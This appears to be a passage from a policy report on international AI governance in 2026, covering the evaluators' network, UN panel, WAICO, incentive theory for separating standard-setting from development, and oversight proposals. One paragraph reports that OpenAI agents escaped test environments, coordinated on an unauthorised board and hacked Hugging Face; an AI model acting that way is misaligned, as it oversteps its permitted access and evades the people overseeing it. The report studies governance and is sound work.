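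The network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models, in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance recommends that evaluators first define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks, then keep the model's settings and the scoring comparable with other people's tests. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the logs an evaluator should keep. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the American standards agency.

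This is close to what a technical standard on testing would contain. But evaluators can ignore it without penalty, and no scheme certifies those who follow it. The network's methods can gain more authority by becoming part of a formal standard, as some may through ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's project in SC 42.

That route may not suit the most dangerous capabilities. Canada's institute, in a paper for the network, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but should withhold some material, such as data on biological or chemical weapons and details of jailbreaks. Publishing this material could help an attacker, and it could spoil the test because developers might train a model on the questions, deliberately or not. ISO and IEC publish their standards, so a standard for testing whether a model can help build a weapon would probably have to describe only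 the procedure and leave the questions with a few trusted laboratories.

Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems under realistic conditions, including the tools and software around a model, because a model tested alone may behave differently from the product people use. The French institute advised institutes with little time or computing power to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Light tests can then show whether a longer one is worthwhile. The network plans to focus on agents next.

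### The UN's panel and dialogue

Unlike the OECD, the G7 and the testing network, the UN includes both the United States and China. Its two new AI bodies have correspondingly modest mandates. Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), sets out their terms of reference.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses existing research and produces a yearly summary report, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore tell governments what researchers know about agents that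 escape their test environments, but not which containment test a developer should have to pass.

The panel can also publish shorter briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a September 2026 brief described how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An account from a panel that no company controls helps people draft standards because it identifies failures that tests should catch. But the panel has no right to inspect laboratories, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers disclose.

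The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, first held in July 2026. Companies and others also take part. The panel presents its report there, and the chairs summarise the discussion, but the meeting does not adopt rules. Magliveras concluded that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can lead to binding regulation, and noted that the UN was not discussing an AI treaty.

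Interest in AI has grown at the UN. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI; four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. That same month, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

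Unlike the panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council can bind states. But the United States has a veto there, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". As long as the United States holds that position, the Council will not impose a standard on American developers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

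China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. Article 2 of the agreement gives it four purposes: to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and fair environment, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI. That limit could be hard to apply to a model such as Claude Mythos 5, because its skill at exploiting software flaws is useful to both companies and armies.

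The founding signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, according to the full list in РИА Новости's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Eight more states, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kenya is the only member of the testing network on either list. By November there were 38 signatories. China is the only signatory with developers near the frontier, so any standard WAICO wrote for frontier models would at first mainly affect Chinese companies.

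WAICO's functions under Article 3 include aligning and coordinating members' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Интерфакс's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia's government spoke of making technical standards more consistent, while Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reported that Kazakhstan expected common approaches to standardisation. Aligning standards does not necessarily mean writing them, and WAICO has no drafting committee. Its only organs are a Council of all members and a Secretariat, but the Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a drafting committee later.

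WAICO could also influence standards without drafting any if its members agreed on how to vote in other standards bodies. Thirteen votes can block a draft in SC 42, and WAICO has about three times that many signatories. But national standards bodies do not always take instructions from foreign ministries, and they would have to give technical reasons for voting no. WAICO's members have shown no sign so far of planning to vote together, though doing so would fit the wording of Article 3.

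If WAICO published its own standards, they might count as international standards under the WTO's agreement, which requires the issuing body to have open membership. Article 10 opens WAICO to every state without conditions, but the Council must approve each application, so a challenger could argue that WAICO is not fully open.

The Council decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. Magliveras was worried by how few states might decide under this rule, and put the minimum at 13 votes in an organisation of 29 members and one vote in an organisation of three. Both figures are one vote too low. At least 20 of 29 members must attend, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. At least two of three members must attend, and two-thirds of two rounds up to two.

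| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

His worry still holds after the correction. With 38 members, 18 could adopt a decision that the other 20 had not supported. The number would be lower if some members present abstained, since only members who vote count towards the two-thirds. China would have one vote, like every other member, and no veto, so its influence would depend on persuasion and on what it offers other members.

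**Funding.** Member states will pay yearly contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council may take a country's level of development into account. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. An AI developer could therefore help to fund a body that aligns the standards for its products. The agreement requires the Council to approve each contribution and prohibits contributions that distort the organisation's purposes. How well these safeguards work will depend on financial rules that the Council has yet to adopt. The budget, staff numbers, the powers of the Council's chair and any programme of work on standards are also not public.

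Article 3 of the WAICO agreement lists forms of cooperation, such as sharing good practice, building members' capacity in AI and supporting open-source development. It does not provide for inspecting developers, certifying models or imposing fines. Magliveras thought that WAICO might one day produce binding norms without a further treaty, but any such norms would apply to companies through their governments. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, proposed a WAICO with binding safety standards, powers to monitor compliance and its own facility for evaluating frontier models. States would begin with a general convention and accept stricter duties later through separate protocols. The signed agreement is much closer to the general convention than to the protocols.

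China has emphasized development, so WAICO's work on technical standards may come later. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in November that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

WAICO has a seat in Shanghai and 38 signatories, but it may not legally exist yet. Under Article 15, its founding agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it first, on 6 November 2026 (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month (Вести.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Клерк.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives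 the same date for the Russian decree, so one of the two may be an error. It names no third state that has ratified, and without one the agreement is not in force.

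## The case for separating standard-setting from control of development

Today's standards bodies are separate from frontier AI development by default. If governments founded a joint project or a licensing authority, they would have to decide whether it should write its own safety standards. Supporters of separation would give that work to another organisation. Their arguments concern incentives, outsiders' trust, the concentration of power, and the different memberships needed for setting standards and controlling development.

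### Work that funders can see

Governments that paid for a joint project could easily see when a model was finished and how it scored on benchmarks. They would find it much harder to see whether the project's safety standard was strict enough, because the main benefit of a good standard is accidents that never happen. The project's managers could therefore neglect safety without being dishonest, by spending their time on work that others notice.

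The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the general theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from one task to another. In one of their examples, teachers who earn more when pupils do well in tests may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

In the model, a worker divides effort (t) among several tasks. The effort has a personal cost, C(t), and brings the employer a benefit, B(t). The employer sees only a noisy measurement of each task, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission (α) on each measurement. When the measurement errors are independent, the best contract maximises

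B(t) − C(t) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

where σ² is the noise in measuring a task and r is the worker's dislike of risk. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. The employer also has to accept that workers will choose whatever effort suits them best under the commissions on offer.

A higher commission on an easily measured task draws effort away from the others. If a badly measured task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage. The employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, when two workers carry different workloads, the employer should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The worker with the easy-to-measure tasks can then have strong incentives, because that worker has no hard-to-measure task to neglect. Applied to AI, this suggests rewarding a laboratory for results while giving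 the standard-setting body a steady budget that does not depend on how many models pass.

Public ownership would not remove the problem. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argued that public bodies are often harder to assess than firms because they have several goals, no agreed way to weigh them and few similar organisations to compare with. Officials seldom earn large bonuses, so they respond to their career prospects, which may depend more on succeeding at one clear mission than on balancing two. Few people at a joint project would build a reputation by delaying a model.

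### Dividing 100 hours

An example with invented numbers shows how much separation could help. A body has 100 hours to divide between building AI (d hours) and checking it (s hours), where checking includes writing the standard. The public gains 10√d + 10√s, so the first hours on either job are worth more than later ones. The public gains the most, about 141, when the body spends 50 hours on each.

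Now suppose the body's funders see only half the value of its checking. Its managers maximise 10√d + 5√s instead. They move hours into building until an extra hour earns them the same credit in either job, at 80 hours of building and 20 of checking. The public's gain falls to about 134.

If one body has 50 hours for building and another has 50 hours for checking, the gain returns to 141. Funders still see only half of what the checkers achieve, but the checkers can't shift their hours to building.

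This improvement of about 5% is easy to lose. If outsiders check about 10% less effectively than insiders would, because they know the model less well, the gain falls back to 134. The same happens if the outsiders are just as skilled but each body spends five of its 50 hours coordinating with the other.

| Share of checking's value that funders see | Hours building and checking in one body | Public gain from one body | Loss of checking quality that cancels the benefit of a split |
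|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 64 and 36 | 140 | 2% |
| Half | 80 and 20 | 134 | 10% |
| A quarter | 94 and 6 | 121 | 29% |
| None | 100 and 0 | 100 | 59% |

Much of the dispute over separating standard-setting from control of development depends on how much safety work would go unnoticed in a combined body and how much worse outsiders would be at doing that work. Separation is worth a large loss of expertise if safety failures would otherwise stay hidden until a disaster. But if only a laboratory's own staff can understand its models, separation should be rejected unless almost nobody can see what those staff do about safety.

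Openness can partly replace separation. If a combined body published its test results and incidents, funders might see three quarters of the value of checking instead of half, and a split would hardly be worthwhile. A rule reserving 50 hours for checking would also bring the gain back to 141, provided an auditor could tell real checking from hours that managers had only labelled as checking.

Separating standard-setting from control of development may lose little expertise where governments already test models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that bodies such as Britain's AISI could supply research and advice to standards organisations, and that in the right circumstances they could set standards themselves.

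### Looking for evidence on both sides

Separation could also affect how hard people look for bad news. Tirole considers an official who must search for evidence both for and against a policy change. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) later analyzes the problem more fully.

Suppose one committee has to find out whether a new model is useful enough for wide release and whether it is dangerous enough to withdraw from its early testers. The committee releases the model if it finds evidence only of sufficient usefulness, and withdraws it if it finds evidence only of sufficient danger. If it finds evidence of both or neither, the model stays in limited testing. People outside the committee see only the decision, so they reward the committee for reaching one.

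Suppose each search has a 60% chance of finding something. A committee that looks only for benefits has a 60% chance of a visible result. If it also looks for dangers, it does twice the work and its chance of a visible result falls to 48%, because each side wins only when its own search succeeds and the other fails, which happens 24% of the time. Tirole shows that when each search is more likely than not to succeed, no reward based on the decision alone will make one official search both sides. Two officials will each search one side if each earns a reward only when their own side wins. At these odds, the reward has to be a little over four times the cost of a search.

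In a separated design, the laboratory would make the case for the model and the standard-setting body would look for reasons to hold it back. The drawback of using advocates is that they conceal evidence against their own side. A laboratory that came across a danger would have little reason to report it, and a standard-setting body might keep quiet about a benefit. Tirole notes that one official does as well as two if the employer can reward the evidence itself. The argument for separation is therefore weaker for a body that has to publish its test logs, since outsiders could then judge how it looked for evidence as well as what it decided.

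### A verdict that outsiders can believe

Even an honest laboratory would have trouble proving that it had judged its own model fairly. Suppose outsiders think that one new model in five is dangerous and that every safe model passes its safety test. They expect a judge with a stake in the model to pass half of the dangerous ones, and an independent judge with no stake to pass a tenth. They should then put the chance that a model is dangerous at about 11% if the judge with a stake passes it, and about 2% if the independent judge does. The laboratory may be just as strict as the independent judge, but outsiders have no way to know, so an honest laboratory gains from letting someone else decide whether its model passes.

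Rival governments would be the hardest to reassure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours a joint project led by the United States and open to its allies, and considers including China neither feasible nor desirable. China might then fear that the project's members would use advanced AI against it. Belfield writes that it could respond with measures ranging from sanctions and espionage to blockades and threats of military strikes. To reduce that fear, Belfield suggests that an international agency modelled on the IAEA could oversee the project, and that the project could share redacted risk assessments and test results with its rivals.

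Independence from the laboratory would not be enough to win that trust. If the same allied governments ran both the project and the agency, officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe either. Belfield's agency would also have two missions, promoting access to AI and developing and monitoring safeguards, so its staff could face a milder version of the conflict that separation is meant to remove.

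### Splitting power between regulators

An authority that both wrote the rules and decided who could build frontier AI would have a great deal of power, even if it took safety seriously. Its officials could set a threshold to fit one company's model, or refuse a licence to a company that had criticised them. If a separate organisation set the threshold, the licensing officials would have to apply a rule they did not control, and others could see when they departed from it. That organisation could still loosen the rule, but only in public and for every developer at once.

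Economists have studied a similar division among regulators who may put their own interests first. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) found that splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring a firm between regulators can protect against capture, because each regulator has less discretion to misuse. In their theory, each regulator learns something different about the firm, which makes it harder for the firm to strike an efficient corrupt bargain with either of them.

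In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) model regulators who act at different times. A firm can take costly care to prevent an accident. One monitor may inspect it beforehand, another may investigate after an accident, and the firm may try to bribe either to hide its carelessness. They assume that the cost of paying and concealing a bribe rises faster than the bribe itself. If the cost rose with the square of the bribe, for example, one bribe of 10 would cost 100, while two bribes of 5 would cost 50 in total. A single agency that acts both before and after accidents lets the firm spread its bribes over more occasions, which makes corruption cheaper.

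With separate monitors, an inspector who takes a bribe to overlook carelessness knows that someone else may later uncover both. Hiriart and colleagues conclude that separation makes capture easier to prevent and investigations after accidents more frequent. Canada made this kind of split when it took air accident investigation away from its transport department. In AI, favours to inspectors would more likely be jobs, research money or early access to models than cash, but an official who dealt with the same developer year after year would have more chances to receive them.

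These models separate one regulator from another, so they support keeping a standard-setting body apart from a licensing authority or an accident investigator. They apply less to a joint project that writes its own standards, because the overseer and the developer are the same organisation and no firm needs to bribe a regulator. The case against that arrangement depends more on the incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

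### Many members for rules, few for building

Standard-setting and development have different membership needs, which would be a reason to separate them even if every laboratory were honest and no official abused a licence. A country that has helped to write a standard has more reason to adopt it, and open membership gives the standard more weight in trade law. A joint project to build frontier AI has reason to limit its membership, because each new member is another possible route for theft of the model's weights. Belfield points to Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Standards bodies usually publish their texts, so there is much less to steal from them.

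Setting standards and controlling development also suit different decision rules. For the joint project, Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by funding, and finds that each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the final decisions and consult its partners, who could leave if they objected. A laboratory could work on those terms, but China and the 38 signatories of WAICO would be unlikely to accept a standard that the US government could settle alone.

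In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view about scientific reports on AI. They thought no single institution could be inclusive, quick, expert and independent at once. They recommended a broad UN report that governments would help write over several years, and a separate annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The two teams could share advisers or observe each other's meetings, but too close a connection might slow the scientists down or compromise their work.

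Pouget and colleagues were dividing two kinds of report, but by analogy their reasoning suggests that wide and narrow memberships belong in different organisations. This creates a difficulty for standards, because a safety standard for frontier AI needs wide acceptance and also has to keep up with new models. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier states, or allied states with the right expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that such groups can find it harder to recruit other countries later. The membership argument could therefore lead to two standard-setting bodies, a small one for urgent tests and a large one that later turns them into international standards.

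### Objections from theory

One objection to separation is that nobody would be clearly to blame for a disaster. If a model that met the standard caused serious harm, the laboratory could blame the standard, and the standard-setting body could blame how the laboratory applied it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model partly answers this objection. In it, making two people jointly responsible for the same task is never best, because both then bear the risk of a misleading measurement when only one needs to. Separation can follow this rule by making the standard-setting body responsible for the threshold and the laboratory responsible for meeting it. This works only if the threshold is precise. If the standard asked for "adequate" testing, an investigator could not tell whose failure had caused the harm.

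Building and checking may also be impossible to separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that an employer cannot always separate quality from output, since a worker can usually go faster by taking less care. Engineers make safety decisions throughout training, and Ho and colleagues point out that safety research may work best close to development. Supporters of separation can reply that they want an outside body to write the standard and make the final judgement, while the laboratory keeps its own safety staff. This is reasonable, but the laboratory would still divide its time between progress and care, and the standard would limit how far it can neglect care only in the areas the standard covers.

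Two overseers may also fail to coordinate. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, modelled two regulators of one firm. When the regulators did not fully coordinate, they monitored the firm more but set it easier cost targets. If AI oversight worked the same way, a developer might face more inspections against a weaker standard. The model concerns costs, not safety, and it applies where both bodies set demands for the developer. The risk is smaller if one body writes the standard and the other only applies it.

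The most practical objection is that the laboratory, which would have the engineers, the computers and the model, would ignore the weaker standard-setting body, which would have only a document. Tirole's analysis of government ministries suggests a remedy. When a public enterprise overspends on the first stage of a large project, a ministry that weighs only the remaining costs against the benefits will often pay to finish it. The managers can foresee this, so they have little reason to control costs early on. Tirole's solution is to hand the decision to a stricter finance ministry whenever the first stage runs over budget.

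The leaders of a joint project would face the same temptation if a model gave worrying test results after they had spent most of its training budget. A rule could pass the decision to another body as soon as the model failed a recorded test, and engineers who expected that would have more reason to deal with dangers early. Tirole gives two conditions for this split to work. A superior must not be able to take over both roles, since that would recreate a single decision-maker. The two bodies also must not settle the matter between themselves without requiring any change from the managers.

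A standard-setting body that could halt training would have some control over development, so the two functions would no longer be fully separate. Supporters can avoid this by giving national regulators the power to halt training. The regulators would then apply the standard without having written it.

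## Proposed designs that keep the two apart

Two detailed proposals separate the roles by having an international body write the standards and leaving the power to halt training with national regulators. In one, the body also checks companies and data centres, while in the other it checks whether countries regulate their companies properly. Governments' proposals from 2026 list functions for a new institution but give little detail about its powers.

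### Four institutions and one training run

Belfield describes four institutions that could reinforce each other: domestic regulators, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that produce advanced chips, and the allied project led by the United States. If all four existed and the project planned to train a model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, the training run would be ten times the threshold for Belfield's domestic rules.

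The project would first need chips, so it would promise to buy the next generation before it was made. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and sellers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Member states would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards.

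Because the computers would be in the United States, the project would send the American regulator a safety case before training began. A safety case is a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. It would cover the model's expected abilities, the project's security and its testing plans, and outside assessors could comment on it. At first the project would only have to notify the regulator, but it might eventually need approval.

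During training, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the data centre was using its chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared run. A small sample can be enough. If a hidden run occupied 5% of the chips and a busy chip always answered late, 100 challenges would catch at least one such chip 99.4% of the time. The auditors would learn nothing about the content of the computation. Belfield proposes halting runs that break the rules, and possibly penalising the laboratory and the data centre.

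Once the model was ready, independent testers such as Britain's AISI would examine it, and the regulator would decide whether the project could release it. The regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The project could then run the model itself for users in member countries, or transfer the weights to licensed companies and public agencies there. The international agency could oversee the project, the transfer and the recipients.

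| Stage | Who checks | Who could stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The agency, which judges whether the country complies | Chip-exporting states |
| Training | The American regulator, with outside assessors and auditors | The American regulator |
| Release | Independent testers | The American regulator |
| Transfer to other countries | The agency | Belfield does not say |

A regulator with these powers could have judged Claude Fable 5 before its release, so the Commerce Department would not have had to fall back on export controls.

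The US government would have a large role in three of the four institutions in Belfield's plan. It would make the project's final decisions, regulate the project and belong to the chip agreement. The American regulator would therefore judge a model that its own government had chosen to build, which is close to the conflict of interest in a combined design. The US government would not have a large role in the fourth institution, the agency, which Belfield expects to consist of American allies, without China.

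Those allies would have some leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all have companies in the supply chain for advanced chips, and their governments could withhold the next generation of chips if the agency found American regulation too weak. But the chips already in the data centre would keep working, so the sanction would mainly affect the project's next model. The threat would also be hard to carry out because, as Belfield notes, the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China.

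Changes to chips could give outsiders a faster way to intervene. With remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop unless another party kept renewing a digital certificate. With multiparty control, a large training run could not begin until every party had approved it cryptographically. Belfield proposes both mainly to deter smuggling and does not name the parties. Anyone who held a key would have a veto over training, so if the agency held one, the body that wrote the standards would share control of development.

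The chip agreement could also have a great deal of control over who builds frontier AI, without owning a laboratory. In a later phase of Belfield's plan, the agreement's members would sell the most advanced chips to the joint project first, or only to the project. No law would ban private developers from building frontier AI, but they would have to join the project, build smaller models or adapt the project's models.

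All this assumes that progress continues to depend on very large concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computing power a frontier model needs, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for national regulation and certify countries that had adopted them and could enforce them. It would resemble the bodies that audit countries' aviation safety and money-laundering controls. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

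In the version they sketch, each country would license three things:

- **Large models.** Before training one, a developer would describe the data, hardware and training method to its national regulator.
- **Companies that train them.** A licence would depend on the company's security and its record of following the rules.
- **Large data centres.** Operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

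Their example of a threshold for large models is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Belfield's. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would have needed a licence under the lower threshold but would not have been subject to the extra rules under the higher one. The thresholds in both proposals are expected to change as the technology improves.

Suppose a company trains a large model without a licence and its national regulator does nothing. The international organisation could find that the regulator had failed and refuse to certify the country, but it could not fine the company or switch off the model. Other countries' laws would then bar products developed with AI from that country, and might also stop exports of advanced chips to it. The international sanction in Belfield's design also falls on a whole country.

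Careful companies would therefore be penalised along with the careless one, which would give them a reason to want a strict regulator at home. But the organisation might hesitate to use such a broad penalty, and only the national regulator could punish the offending company alone.

The pressure on a country would depend on how much of its trade was with participating states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country earns $10 billion a year from exporting AI products and that meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion.

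| Share of its AI exports that participating states buy | Yearly loss without certification | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | Stay out |
| 20% | $2 billion | Either |
| 50% | $5 billion | Meet the standards |

Trager and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to start with a few states and expand. In this example, a small group would attract no new members until its members bought a fifth of the country's AI exports, so the founders would need to include at least one large market.

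A stricter version would require a country to put the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. This requirement would make punishment the default, and a government that wanted to avoid imposing it would have to get the rules changed. Countries would find this version harder to agree on at the outset. If a major market later left, other countries might drop the requirement or leave too.

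The import ban may be the weakest part of the design. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped to design it, and the proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. It argues that trade law would probably allow the restrictions, because the main WTO agreements on goods and services both have exceptions for safety and essential security. Those exceptions would extend to online AI services, which the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade doesn't cover. But a country might have to show that its restriction was necessary and that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A ban on a dangerous model would be easier to defend than a ban on a car whose maker had used that model for a minor task, such as drafting the manual.

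#### Who would see the models

National regulators would act as a firewall between frontier developers and the international organisation. The United States could inspect its own companies without showing their methods to officials from China, and China could do the same. This would make the organisation easier for both countries to accept, but the organisation would have to judge a regulator's work largely from the outside. It could also struggle to write some standards. To choose a sensible threshold for computing power, for example, it would need to know how efficient the latest training methods were.

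Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it. This would protect secrets, but other countries would have to trust that the state was not simply recommending what suited its own developers.

Smaller countries could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, which would save them the cost of building a regulator. The organisation would then both write the standards and check those companies' compliance, but the home country would still impose any penalties.

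The proposal is less definite about whether the same body should write the standards for countries and certify them. Its list of the regime's elements gives both jobs to the International AI Organization, while its conclusion describes a standard-setting body and a certification body. An organisation with both jobs could quietly loosen its standard to avoid refusing to certify a powerful country. Separate bodies would still have to talk regularly, since certifiers are the first to discover where a standard is unclear.

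Trager and colleagues consider making the organisation a UN agency, an independent non-profit body or a partnership that includes companies and charities. They suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, alongside seats for other countries, technical experts and civil society. Leading countries might refuse to join without such seats, but the United States and China would then help to govern the organisation that certified them.

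### Adding a joint laboratory

A body that certifies countries does not need its own laboratory, but states could build one alongside it. Trager and colleagues say a research centre modelled on CERN could complement the organisation they propose by supplying findings for its safety standards. The Governance Organization and Frontier AI Collaborative described by Ho and colleagues form a similar pair.

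Each proposal links the laboratory and the standard-setter differently. In Trager and colleagues' plan, the laboratory mainly informs the standard-setter. In Belfield's, the agency could also oversee the laboratory. Ho and colleagues propose offering access to technology as a reward. Unless the standards body decided which countries qualified, the laboratory's managers could favor countries that supported them, which could give the laboratory some influence over compliance.

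Even a laboratory that only supplied research would need an outside check on its own models. Under the country-certification design, the host country's regulator would do this check. But the host would probably have competed hard to host the laboratory, so an inspector from the international organisation might be a better choice.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In 2023, Trager and colleagues recommended that states agree on the structure of the new regime within six months of a global summit. Three years later, heads of government were still proposing to explore the idea. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal during the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European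 Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

The Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

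The institution proposed in the Call would not build AI, so its standard-setting would be separate from AI development. The Call does not separate standard-setting from verification, but its phrase "enable verification" is ambiguous. The institution might inspect data centres itself, as Belfield's agency eventually would, or only supply methods for national regulators to use. Støre's comparison of the institution to the IAEA, reported in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), suggests inspections, but the Call does not commit the signatories to them.

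Some news reports made the Call sound stronger than it is. The Call never uses the word "binding", although cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards. The Call describes testing as "mandatory" within protocols that companies would develop, but it does not say who would compel them to test. If a developer crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, but the Call gives nobody the power to halt a model.

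A meeting could still be useful if its members had agreed beforehand what to do. They might agree, for example, that national regulators must suspend training until an outside evaluator has examined the model. Without such an agreement, governments would start negotiating when they most needed to act, and the developer could continue training in the meantime.

The countries that signed control few frontier developers. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing at launch. The Netherlands signed and is home to ASML, a key company in the chip supply chain, so it could take part in something like Belfield's chip agreement. However, the Call does not mention chips.

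Britain's absence was not necessarily a rejection of the idea. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that the British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council on 23 September for common testing standards and for verification that would let states see what frontier models can do. At least one leading developer therefore accepts in principle that others should check its work.

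Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions for offenders. This is a better argument against waiting for a new institution than against creating one. National regulators do most of the enforcing in both Belfield's design and Trager and colleagues', so stronger enforcement now would help build what both need.

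On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, to support a joint declaration. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and that a public directory would include non-sensitive test results. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The declaration included frontier developers, which the Call could only address from outside, but those developers would themselves provide the means of stopping their models.

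### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore signed the Call and went a little further five days later. In a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states to consider "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares this to the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions for later action. Governments could sign such a treaty before agreeing on technical thresholds, but they could then fail to agree on any.

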